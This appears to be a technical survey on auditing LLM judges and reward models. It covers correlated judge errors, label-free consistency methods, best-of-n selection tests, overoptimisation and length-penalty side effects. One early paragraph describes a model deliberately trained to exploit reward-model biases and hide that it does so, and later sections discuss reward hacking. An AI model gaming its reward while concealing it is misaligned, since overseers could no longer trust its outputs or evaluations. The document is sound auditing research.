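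The method could still detect the planted bias when the noise was much larger than the bias. It did best when a feature appeared in a good share of responses but not in nearly all of them, as expected of a method that compares responses with and without the feature. Wang and colleagues plot detection rates for each condition but give no overall figure. Each rate comes from only ten trials, so even ten successes would give a lower confidence limit of about 72%.

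*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a related test on a language model rather than an evaluator. Four teams investigated a model that its developers had trained to exploit reward-model biases and to hide that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues have released a replica of the model for testing other auditing methods. A similar public collection of reward models with planted biases would let teams compare search methods. Detection rates on it would probably overstate how well the methods find unlisted biases, because people can only plant biases they have thought of, and a language model is likely to think of those too.

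## Comparing evaluators when there are no reference labels

A team without reference labels can still compare its judges with each other, but trusting the ones that usually side with the majority can favor biased judges if most of them share the same bias. Suppose five judges each compare 100 pairs of answers. Three prefer longer answers and pick the wrong answer on the same 20 pairs. The other two don't have this bias and make five mistakes each, all on different pairs and none on those 20.

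| | Each biased judge | Each sound judge |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which it matches the majority | 100 | 75 |
| Pairs it gets right | 80 | 95 |

The three biased judges always outvote the other two, so their verdict is the majority verdict. A sound judge disagrees with the majority on the 20 pairs the majority gets wrong and on the five the sound judge gets wrong. A team that dropped the judges that disagreed most with the majority would lose its two best judges and keep three biased ones that agree perfectly.

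### The Dawid-Skene model

Some methods are more careful than counting matches. The best known comes from medicine. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate the error rates of people compiling patient records when nobody knows the true answers.

This is possible because, as with duplicate annotation, the agreement between judges depends on their accuracy. Suppose judge $j$ is right with probability $p_j$ whichever answer is better, and let $a_j = 2p_j - 1$, which is zero for guessing and one for a perfect judge. If two judges err independently, they agree with probability

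$$p_jp_k + (1-p_j)(1-p_k) = \frac{1 + a_ja_k}{2}$$

Doubling the agreement rate and subtracting one therefore gives $c_{jk} = a_ja_k$. Three judges give three such equations, and if all three judges are better than chance, the solution is

$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}}$$

For example, suppose three judges have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. The first and second agree on 74% of pairs, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. For the first judge, the formula gives $a_1 = \sqrt{0.48 \times 0.32/0.24} = 0.8$, which is an accuracy of 90%.

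The Dawid-Skene model extends this to any number of judges and verdicts. It estimates how common each true verdict $c$ is, written $\pi_c$, and an error table for each judge. The entry $e_j[k,c]$ is the probability that judge $j$ says $k$ when the truth is $c$. The calculation usually starts from the majority verdicts and alternates between two steps:

1. Take the error tables as given and compute the probability of each true verdict for every item $i$, where $y_{ij}$ is judge $j$'s verdict: $P(z_i = c) \propto \pi_c \prod_j e_j[y_{ij}, c]$.
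2. Take those probabilities as given and re-estimate $\pi_c$ and the error tables.

The product in the first step is valid only if the judges' errors are independent given the true answer. The invented panel breaks this assumption. Three judges with 80% accuracy who erred independently would all be wrong on $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, of pairs, but these three are all wrong on 20%. Because the model assumes independence, it treats their constant agreement as strong evidence that they are right.

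If the method starts from the majority verdicts, the second step rates the biased judges at 100% and the sound ones at 75%. The first step then confirms the majority verdicts, and nothing changes after that. Starting from the judges' true accuracies doesn't help either. In a simple version with one accuracy per judge, 80% for the biased judges and 95% for the sound ones, the first pass gives the sound judges an 85% chance of being right on the 20 disputed pairs. This falls to 54% on the second pass and 6% on the third.

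If judges' errors were independent, the three-judge formula would give a judge the same accuracy in every trio, apart from sampling error. Conflicting estimates therefore suggest that some judges share errors, but they don't show which trio's estimates are right. For example, with two biased judges and one sound one, the formula gives accuracies of 100% for the biased judges and 75% for the sound one. With one biased judge and two sound ones, it gives 78% for the biased judge and 95% for the sound ones, which is nearly right.

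### CARE

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, allow for something other than quality to link the judges' scores. In its simplest form, the idea is that judge $j$ gives response $i$ the score

$$s_{ij} = \lambda_j q_i + \gamma_j c_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $q_i$ is the response's quality and $c_i$ is a hidden confounder, such as length, that sways several judges at once. Judges with a large $\gamma_j$ tend to make the same mistakes.

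CARE looks for both hidden factors in the correlations between judges. It inverts the covariance matrix of their scores to find which judges' scores still move together after accounting for all the others. It then splits the result into $S - L$, where $S$ is mostly zeros and holds direct links between particular judges. The matrix $L$ has low rank, meaning a few patterns generate it, and each pattern corresponds to a hidden factor. A second version, CARE-Tensor, handles yes-or-no verdicts and preferences. It uses $S$ to sort the judges into three groups whose errors are roughly independent once both quality and the confounder are known, then compares all three together.

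The scores alone don't show which factor is quality. By default, CARE treats the strongest factor as quality, which assumes that quality moves the judges' scores together more than anything else does. When that assumption is doubtful, Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items to identify the quality factor, or choosing the factor that affects all judges most evenly.

The default looks unsafe for the invented panel. I measured the strongest pattern in the panel's votes with the first principal component of their correlations, a simpler calculation than CARE's. Weighting the judges by that pattern gives each biased judge a weight of 1 and each sound judge 0.76, so the biased judges would still outvote the sound ones by 3 to 1.5 in total weight.

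Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 benchmarks with 11 to 20 judges of up to 14 billion parameters. CARE had the lowest error on all six benchmarks with numerical scores, on average 17% below simple averaging. The largest reduction they report, 26.8%, is relative to majority voting on UltraFeedback, where majority voting did badly. The reduction there relative to simple averaging was 9%. CARE-Tensor beat all the earlier methods on five of the six benchmarks with two-way verdicts. The version for numerical scores did worse than majority voting on three of them, so choosing the wrong model of the scores can give worse results than ignoring the confounder.

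*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) found smaller gains in a separate comparison, which combined five judges' ratings and measured the rank correlation between the combined ratings and human ratings of summaries, dialogue responses and translations.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.521 | 0.672 | 0.416 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.555 | 0.695 | 0.423 |
| CARE | 0.544 | 0.688 | 0.418 |
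| AGORA | 0.556 | 0.705 | 0.426 |

On a five-point scale, Ahn's own method, AGORA, describes each judge with five numbers instead of the 25 in a Dawid-Skene error table, so it works better on small datasets. With 50 items, Dawid-Skene did slightly worse than the simple average on translations, as did CARE on dialogue. But AGORA also multiplies the judges' probabilities together, and it gives more weight to judges that follow the panel's shared view of quality, so it would favor the three biased judges too.

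CARE may be more useful for finding possible biases. On a set of peer reviews, one of the confounders it identified had a correlation of 0.49 with review length. An auditor could test for a length bias by changing the length of the reviews and rescoring them.

### Nine judges, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much information a panel loses when its members share errors. The nine judges came from seven model families: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had 100 human labels, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

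Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong and computed the correlation between these records for all 36 pairs of judges. If $k$ judges have errors with variance $v$ and average correlation $\bar\phi$, the variance of their average error is $\frac{v}{k}\left(1 + (k-1)\bar\phi\right)$. For $n$ independent judges it would be $v/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

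Correlation between judges reduces the number of effective votes in a nine-judge panel, from nine with no correlation to one with perfect correlation. The average correlation was 0.391, so the panel had $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) = 2.18$ effective votes, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.07 to 2.31. Five judges already provided 1.96, and adding more judges with the same correlation would not raise the total above $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

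Kohli then simulated nine judges with the same error rates but independent errors, allowing for some items being harder than others. The table compares the accuracy of the simulated and real panels, including results from two more sentence datasets and RewardBench.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel majority | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
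| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Other ways of combining the judges' votes did little to narrow the gap between the real and simulated panels. On MNLI, Dawid-Skene lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 70.7%. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, which requires the human labels, raised it to only 72.2%. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap on any of the four datasets. A third method, which also used the correlations between errors, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than majority voting on AlphaNLI. Kohli argues that CARE would face the same limit but didn't test it.

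Unanimous verdicts were also wrong far more often than they would have been if the judges' errors were independent. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with an expected rate of about 0.02%.

Using judges from different companies didn't solve the problem. Judges from the same family had an average correlation only 0.047 higher than judges from different families, and the most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature made almost no difference. Having the judges reason step by step reduced the effective number of votes to 1.94.

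Some of the apparent errors may be defensible readings. People disagreed about many of these items, so two judges that share a sensible minority reading count as making the same mistake. This probably inflates the 22-point gap on MNLI, but it doesn't explain the low number of effective votes, which was still 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

The formula needs reference labels because it uses the judges' errors and not just their verdicts, although Kohli found that the result settled after about 200 items. It also averages over all pairs of judges, which can hide a small group that always errs together. Kohli recommends caution when the effective number of votes is less than half the number of judges. The invented panel has 2.6 effective votes from five judges, so it narrowly passes, even though its majority is less accurate than two of its members. An auditor should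 therefore check the correlation for every pair of judges as well as the average.

### Shared wrong answers across hundreds of models

Shared errors also occur beyond Kohli's nine judges. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions from MMLU. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. For 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

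Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also did, even when they came from different companies. Errors in the answer key may partly explain the second pattern. When the key is wrong, accurate models tend to give the same correct answer, which Kim and colleagues' method counts as a shared error.

They also used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. This judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. To see why it overrates weaker models, suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a weaker model answers 60 correctly, all of them among the judge's 80. The weaker model is also wrong on the 20 questions the judge gets wrong. If it gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 60% of those, it matches the judge on 12 more questions and scores 72% instead of 60%.

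A stronger model gets 95 right, including the 80 that the judge gets right. It matches the judge on those 80 and on about three of the five questions that both get wrong, so it scores 83%. A true difference of 35 points has shrunk to 11. The effect may be smaller when the judge reads a full response, because it might recognise a correct answer it couldn't have produced.

Kim and colleagues found that some of the largest overrating occurred when judges scored models from their own company. This resembles self-preference, but it can also happen because the judge and the model share the same wrong answers, even if the judge has no bias toward a familiar style.

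### Biases that judges share but people don't

Comparing judges with each other can't reveal a bias they all have. For example, all six judges that Maia Polo and colleagues tested gave bold text more weight than human voters did.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports another possible case of bias shared by judges. Three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 151 people rated how 25 models behaved, including their verbosity, meaning how much unrequested material they added. The judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, while people's ratings correlated at 0.44. Contreras warns that checking whether judges agree can't detect biases they share.

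But noise in the human ratings could explain much of that difference. The ratings' reliability for verbosity was only 0.31, and random error weakens correlations. Dividing 0.44 by $\sqrt{0.31}$ to correct for this gives 0.79, close to the judges' figure.

Another of Contreras's results is harder to attribute to noise. The 25 models also filled in a questionnaire about their own behaviour. Their self-ratings on responsiveness, meaning how well a model adapts to the user and engages with the request, had a correlation of 0.53 with the judges' ratings and 0.18 with people's (0.26 after correcting for noise). The judges may therefore share with the models they rate an idea of responsiveness that people don't have. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the difference had a p-value of 0.04 with only 25 models and no correction for multiple tests.

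*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study from the National University of Singapore, found a clearer shared bias. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by school students, and then all 14 judged the feedback. People labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would have been right more than 92% of the time.

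In Jain and colleagues' study of 14 judges, majority voting rejected only 19% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback that at least four judges marked invalid raised this to 31%, while still accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback. However, they needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold. No voting rule could have caught all the invalid feedback, because more than a quarter of it was missed by every judge.

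### What disagreement can prove

When two judges give different verdicts on the same pair, at least one of them is wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, uses this to build an alarm that needs no labels. The user sets a minimum accuracy for each type of verdict, and the alarm goes off if no possible answer key would let every judge meet those minimums.

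The example uses 25 pairs from MT-Bench, which both GPT-4 and the benchmark's authors had graded.

| Grader | A is better | B is better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| The authors | 4 | 18 | 3 |

Suppose both graders were right more than two-thirds of the time on pairs where A was better, on pairs where B was better, and on ties. GPT-4 chose B only ten times, so B could be the right answer for at most 14 pairs, because ten out of 15 is exactly two-thirds. The authors chose A four times and a tie three times, so by the same reasoning A could be better in at most five pairs, and at most four could be ties. That accounts for only 23 of the 25 pairs, so at least one grader must have been right no more than two-thirds of the time on at least one of the three kinds of pair.

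The counts don't support Corrada-Emmanuel's stronger claim that at least one grader can't have been above 50% on every type of verdict. If the answer key had 4 pairs where A was better, 16 where B was better and 5 ties, GPT-4 could have been right on 3, 10 and 3 of these, and the authors on 4, 16 and 3. Both would then be above 50% on all three types.

The alarm doesn't show which grader is at fault, and in this case both were. Judged by the majority of human experts, one grader was right on only one of the four pairs where A was better, and the other was right on only one of the seven ties. The test itself could also be at fault, because it assumes that each pair has a single right answer.

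Agreement between judges doesn't show that they are accurate, because there is always a possible answer key that matches their shared answers. The three biased judges in the invented panel would never set off the alarm on their own. If a sound judge joins them, it disagrees with each of them on 25 of the 100 pairs. Either the sound judge or the biased one must be wrong on each of those pairs, so the two make at least 25 errors between them and can't both be more than 87.5% accurate. A team that required 90% accuracy would learn that at least one judge fell short, but it might still blame the sound one.

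In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) try to identify which individual verdicts are risky. Their score combines how undecided the panel is, how far each judge departs from what the other judges' verdicts predict, and how much the judges' probabilities change when the answers swap places or the rubric changes. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a panel of 17 judges was wrong on 34% of items overall but on only 19.5% of the half with the lowest risk scores.

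That is a useful way to decide what a person should review, but it could miss a bias that every judge shares. Ba and colleagues acknowledge that the first signal can stay low when judges confidently agree on a wrong answer. Changing the order of the answers would also fail to reveal a shared preference for length, so detecting it requires an editing test, such as padding the answers.

### What a few reference labels add

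When judges split into two groups, an expert can find out which group is more accurate by labeling a few of the pairs they disagree on. In the invented panel, the three biased judges oppose the two sound ones on 20 pairs. If an expert labels ten of those pairs, the sound judges will be right on all ten. If each side were equally likely to be right on each pair, that would happen only about once in 1,000 times.

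Labelling only disputed pairs misses the errors that all the judges share, so the auditor should also label a random sample of unanimous verdicts. If 9% of them are wrong, as in Kohli's main test, a sample of 30 has a 94% chance of including at least one error.

Labels are also necessary for estimating how good a system is from its pass rates. As in the example from Lee and colleagues, a pass rate depends on both the system's quality and the judge's error rates. Jain and colleagues estimate all of these together from the pass rates that 14 judges gave 14 systems, but pass rates alone can't determine them. For example, two quite different explanations can fit the same results:

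| | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs from system A | 90% | 95% |
| Good outputs from system B | 80% | 90% |
| Judge 1 passes, of good and bad outputs | 98% and 80% | 98% and 62% |
| Judge 2 passes, of good and bad outputs | 96% and 70% | 96% and 44% |

Under both explanations, judge 1 passes 96.2% of system A's outputs and 94.4% of system B's, while judge 2 passes 93.4% and 90.8%. Labelling one system's outputs would show which explanation is correct, because it would measure each judge's two rates directly.

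Jain and colleagues' results fit this. With no labelled systems, their largest error in estimating the share of valid feedback was 15.8 percentage points. With one labelled system, their method did about as well as the best voting rule, and with five the error fell to 1.2 points.

The last figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Each test used labels for five of the six systems and estimated the sixth, so 1.2 points is the average error over six tests, not the largest error among several systems. The systems were also similar, so guessing that the sixth matched the average of the other five, without using any judges, would have been off by 2.3 points on average. The method also assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same for a new system, and in Schultzberg's example a small change in those rates made an improvement look like a loss.

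Judges also can't replace most of the reference labels when a team needs a precise estimate of a strong model's accuracy. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no debiasing method can cut the number of labels needed by more than half.

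## Testing a reward model by what it selects and trains

Accuracy on an audit set measures how well a reward model ranks existing responses. In use, the reward model selects the highest-scoring of many new responses, or provides the scores used to train another model. Both uses favour whatever the reward model overrates, so a bias that causes few errors on the audit set can change most of the responses users see.

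### Padding and noise under selection

Suppose responses vary in quality $q$ and padding $p$, which are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution. A biased evaluator gives each response the score $q + 0.5p$. A noisy evaluator gives it $q + 0.5\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with the same distribution as the padding. Both scores have a correlation of $\rho = 1/\sqrt{1.25}$, or 0.894, with quality. For normally distributed scores, the share of pairs that an evaluator ranks correctly is

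$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

This is 85% for both evaluators, so their accuracy can't tell them apart.

Each evaluator now picks the best of $n$ responses. If $m_n$ is the average maximum of $n$ standard normal draws, the selected response's quality is on average $0.894\,m_n$ above the mean. Under the biased evaluator, its padding is also $0.447\,m_n$ above the mean on average. The table gives these increases in standard deviations.

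| Responses to choose from | Quality, either evaluator | Padding, biased evaluator | Padding, noisy evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.58 | 0.79 | 0 |
| 64 | 2.10 | 1.05 | 0 |

Selecting from more responses makes the bias easier to see. With 100 prompts, the average padding has a standard error of about 0.1. The increase in padding is therefore about 2.5 standard errors when the evaluator chooses between two responses and more than ten when it chooses from 64.

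Training also changes what a model writes, because the model learns what high-scoring responses have in common. Padding recurs in those responses, so the model can learn to pad. It can't learn from the noise if the errors really have no pattern, but errors that look random to an auditor may still follow a feature that nobody has measured.

Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point $\pi_0$. The best possible result is

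$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$. In the example, training against the biased evaluator raises average quality by $1/\beta$ and average padding by $0.5/\beta$. A smaller $\beta$ allows more of both.

So far the padding has done no harm. Suppose instead that a response's value to its reader is $q - p^2/2$, so that a little padding does little harm and a lot does much more. With $k = 1/\beta$, training changes the average value by $k - k^2/8$ and raises the average score by $1.25k$. The average value peaks at $k = 4$, where it has risen by 2. At $k = 8$ it is back to its starting level, though the average score has risen by 10. This fall in value while the score keeps rising is called overoptimisation, and curves that plot it go back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*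 (2023).

### Running the test

A selection test needs no training:

1. Collect prompts like those the system will face, including some with checkable answers.
2. Sample 64 responses to each prompt from at least two models of different families.
3. Score every response and measure several features, such as length, formatting, stated confidence and agreement with the user.
4. Compute the average correctness and the average of each feature for the best of 1, 2, 4, 16 and 64.
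5. Where the selected response is correct, compare its features with those of the other correct responses to the same prompt.

The same samples serve for every $n$. Sort the $N$ responses to a prompt from the lowest score to the highest. The response in position $i$ is the best of $n$ randomly chosen ones with probability

$$\binom{i-1}{n-1} \Big/ \binom{N}{n}$$

Weighting each response's correctness and features by this probability gives the expected result of best-of-$n$ selection without any further sampling.

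The last step matters because selection can increase a feature simply because it correlates with quality. If length had a correlation of 0.3 with quality, a perfect evaluator choosing the best of 64 responses would raise length by 0.3 × 2.34, or 0.70 standard deviations. When correctness is the standard, comparing only correct responses removes most of this effect.

Using two models makes the test less likely to miss a bias. If a model never flatters its users, the evaluator has no flattery to select, so a test using only that model would miss a bias towards flattery.

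If correctness stops improving as $n$ grows but length keeps rising, the evaluator is probably selecting for length. If neither rises, the evaluator may have too little information to choose well, which is a different fault from bias.

Best-of-$n$ selection depends only on the order of the scores, whereas training also depends on their size. Multiplying every reward by three doesn't change which response is selected, but it has the same effect on training as dividing $\beta$ by three. Selection is also limited to responses the model already writes. A team that will train on the rewards therefore also needs to do a short training run and take the same measurements on the trained model's responses.

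### Judges that score well and select badly

A judge can agree fairly well with reference scores and still be poor at choosing between responses. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score, from 0 to 100, four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all responses. Its top choice was the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

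Landesberg also measures recovery, the share of the possible improvement that the judge achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's choice} - \text{quality of a random choice}}{\text{quality of the best response} - \text{quality of a random choice}}$$

The judge's recovery was 21.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 18.9% to 23.3%.

The overall correlation was misleading because some prompts get better responses than others, whichever model answers. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Selection uses only the differences between responses to the same prompt, where the correlation was 0.27. These within-prompt differences contribute

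$$0.27 \times \sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19} \approx 0.06$$

to the overall correlation of 0.47. The remaining 0.41 comes from agreement about which prompts got good responses, and this is no help in choosing between four answers to the same question.

Ties made the choice harder. The judge used only about 20 different scores and gave equal scores to 67% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt. When Landesberg asked the same judge to compare two responses directly, on 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Both recovery figures include 500 easy pairs with a deliberately unhelpful response. The gains were less consistent when the judge had to choose from four responses with a limited number of calls. Direct comparison also brings back position bias and can require many more judgments. Comparing every pair among 64 responses takes 2,016 comparisons, though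 a knockout tournament needs only 63.

The candidates were probably harder to separate than those in many applications, since two of the four came from the same model with the same instructions. Errors in the reference scores, which Landesberg took from an earlier project, would also lower the within-prompt correlation. The results don't show whether the judge's mistakes correlate with a feature. Low recovery can result from noise, ties or bias, so an auditor should report it together with the changes in features.

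*Time to REFLECT* (2026) found a similar gap for judges of research agents, which are AI systems that search for evidence and use tools. Judges were less accurate when they had to score a verified run above all of four to seven flawed runs than when they had to score it above just one. Accuracy fell most when the flaws were in the process rather than the final result. Some decline is inevitable, however, even if a judge is just as good at comparing two runs. A judge that independently gets each comparison right 80% of the time would score the verified run above all four flawed runs 41% of the time, and above all seven 21% of the time.

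### Do benchmark scores predict selection and training?

Benchmark scores predict reasonably well how good a reward model is at selecting responses when the models compared differ widely in quality. *RewardBench 2* tested this by having 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses to questions from seven benchmarks, covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and following instructions. A reward model's average RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average performance of its selections. *RM-Bench* reported in 2024 that reward models with higher scores on its test also produced larger gains from best-of-$n$ selection in code and mathematics.

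A correlation across 113 models of very different quality is less useful for choosing between two good ones. It is also of little use for detecting bias, because most of the seven benchmarks check only whether the answer is right. A reward model could consistently pick the longest correct answer without lowering the correlation.

Benchmark scores predict the results of training less well. *RewardBench 2* describes training runs that used 17 reward models and all started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Very low benchmark scores gave some warning of poor results, but reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced models of similar quality. Those models' test averages were close to the 60.3 of a comparison model trained on the same preference data without a separate reward model.

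Some high-scoring reward models gave much worse results when they and the model in training had different starting points, or when they had learned from a different set of prompts. *RewardBench 2* therefore advises teams to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own starting model instead of using the top reward model itself.

The similar results among the better reward models may hide differences in overoptimisation. For each reward model, the comparison uses the best checkpoint from several runs with different settings. A run that peaked early and then collapsed would look as good as one that reached the same peak and stayed there. A team that can't check quality during training can't tell when to stop, so it should compare reward models over the whole training curve.

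*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench, an older benchmark, correlated with worse results after training.

### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Training can also show what happens when a team tries to remove a bias. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a penalty on length:

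$$\tilde{r} = r - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

Lamparth and colleagues took the reward $r$ from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and the prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. They trained the model with GRPO, which samples several responses to each prompt and pushes the model towards those that score above the group's average. Each run had 600 steps, a learning rate of 0.00003 and a $\beta$ of 0.02. They used penalties of $\lambda = 0$, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each.

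| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open factual questions) | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | Unchanged | Unchanged |

After training with the penalty, the model was less accurate on open questions and more confident, and its confidence was a worse guide to whether it was right. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy where they had been in the original model, so the penalty caused the change. A team that tracked only length and MMLU would have judged the penalty a success.

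Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. In their account, the penalty lowers the reward for length, so training reinforces another feature that the reward model overrates. That feature could plausibly be confidence, because hedges add words and Fein and colleagues had already found that reward models give lower scores to hedged answers.

The experiment doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that accuracy fell because shorter responses leave less room to work out an answer. Asking the unpenalised model to keep its answers to about 170 tokens would help to test this. If its accuracy also fell to about 41%, brevity alone could explain the loss. The result also comes from one small model and one reward model.

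Other features may also correlate with length. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Responses that took the person's side were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage flattery, though in the training experiment it had no statistically significant effect on how often the model gave in to the user.

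### Six outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify the effects of a correction by comparing a model trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They check whether true quality changed and whether any unwanted feature changed besides the one the correction targets.

| True quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
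|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

If accuracy on open questions is the measure of true quality, the length penalty belongs in the bottom right cell. Fitting a correction on a different audit set can also move it to another cell, and the paper treats this as a separate kind of failure.

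The right-hand column covers any change, including an improvement. If penalising length also reduced flattery, the result would count as contaminated success or substitution. An auditor should therefore report whether the change in each feature was harmful or helpful.

### Why audit scores can't tell a removed bias from a relocated one

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only from an audit set can always distinguish successful correction, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the audit set includes the true quality of every response. They construct four cases with the same audit set, reward model, correction and $\beta$. Only the starting model differs, but each case has a different one of these four outcomes.

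In a version of their example, the reward is length plus confidence plus quality, and only quality has real value. The three features are independent in the audit set, so the auditor correctly measures the weight on length and subtracts the length term. The corrected reward, confidence plus quality, no longer depends on length.

The features may be correlated in the starting model's responses. Suppose each has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and that confidence and quality are uncorrelated. With $\beta = 1$, training moves each feature's average by the sum of its covariances with the rewarded features. Removing length from the reward therefore changes average confidence and average quality by minus their respective correlations with length.

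| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the third row, the starting model's longer responses tend to be less confident, perhaps because they contain more hedges. Rewarding length therefore kept confidence lower, and removing that reward raises it. The audit set contains no information about these correlations, so each audit score is the same in all four rows.

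The paper's proof uses a correlation of +0.5 between the two unwanted features, so removing one makes the other fall. This counts as substitution only because the definition includes any change in the other feature. With a correlation of −0.5, the value used here, the other feature rises and the proof still works.

The theorem assumes that training reaches the optimum given earlier, that each prompt gets a single response, and that rewards and features are bounded on the starting model's responses. It also assumes that no feature is an exact combination of the others and that each can vary while the others stay fixed. The theorem shows that such cases exist but does not show that they are common.

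The proof also requires the audit set to differ from the starting model's responses. If the auditor samples the audit set from the starting model and knows $\beta$, weighting each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ gives an estimate of what training would produce. The estimate is poor when training moves the model far. In the padding example with $\beta = 0.5$, quality rises by 2 and padding by 1, so 10,000 weighted responses carry about as much information as 67 responses from the trained model ($10{,}000 \times e^{-(2^2+1^2)} \approx 67$).

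A matching positive result shows that an auditor can identify the outcome by measuring true quality and the unwanted features on both trained models' responses. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the outcome depends only on how the averages of these measurements change, and it is useful mainly for specifying what to measure. The guarantee covers only the features on the auditor's list, so training could still exploit an unmeasured feature.

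### Corrections that pass an audit

The gap between auditing and use also appears with published corrections. Lamparth and colleagues retested a 2025 method that fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the reward. Across five reward models, the method cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions.

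That figure pools responses to different prompts, so it has the same weakness as the overall correlation in Landesberg's study. After the correction, the four newer reward models all favoured shorter answers among responses to the same prompt, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. On the mathematics problems in GSM8K, all five ended up favouring longer answers. In best-of-$n$ selection, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3.6 points for one reward model. On AlpacaEval, the length-controlled win rate fell in two cases and rose in two.

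A length correction should therefore bring the correlation between length and score close to zero among responses to the same prompt, not just across the pooled data. The auditor should also confirm that the selected responses are no worse. If longer answers are better, reducing the correlation to zero may overcorrect.

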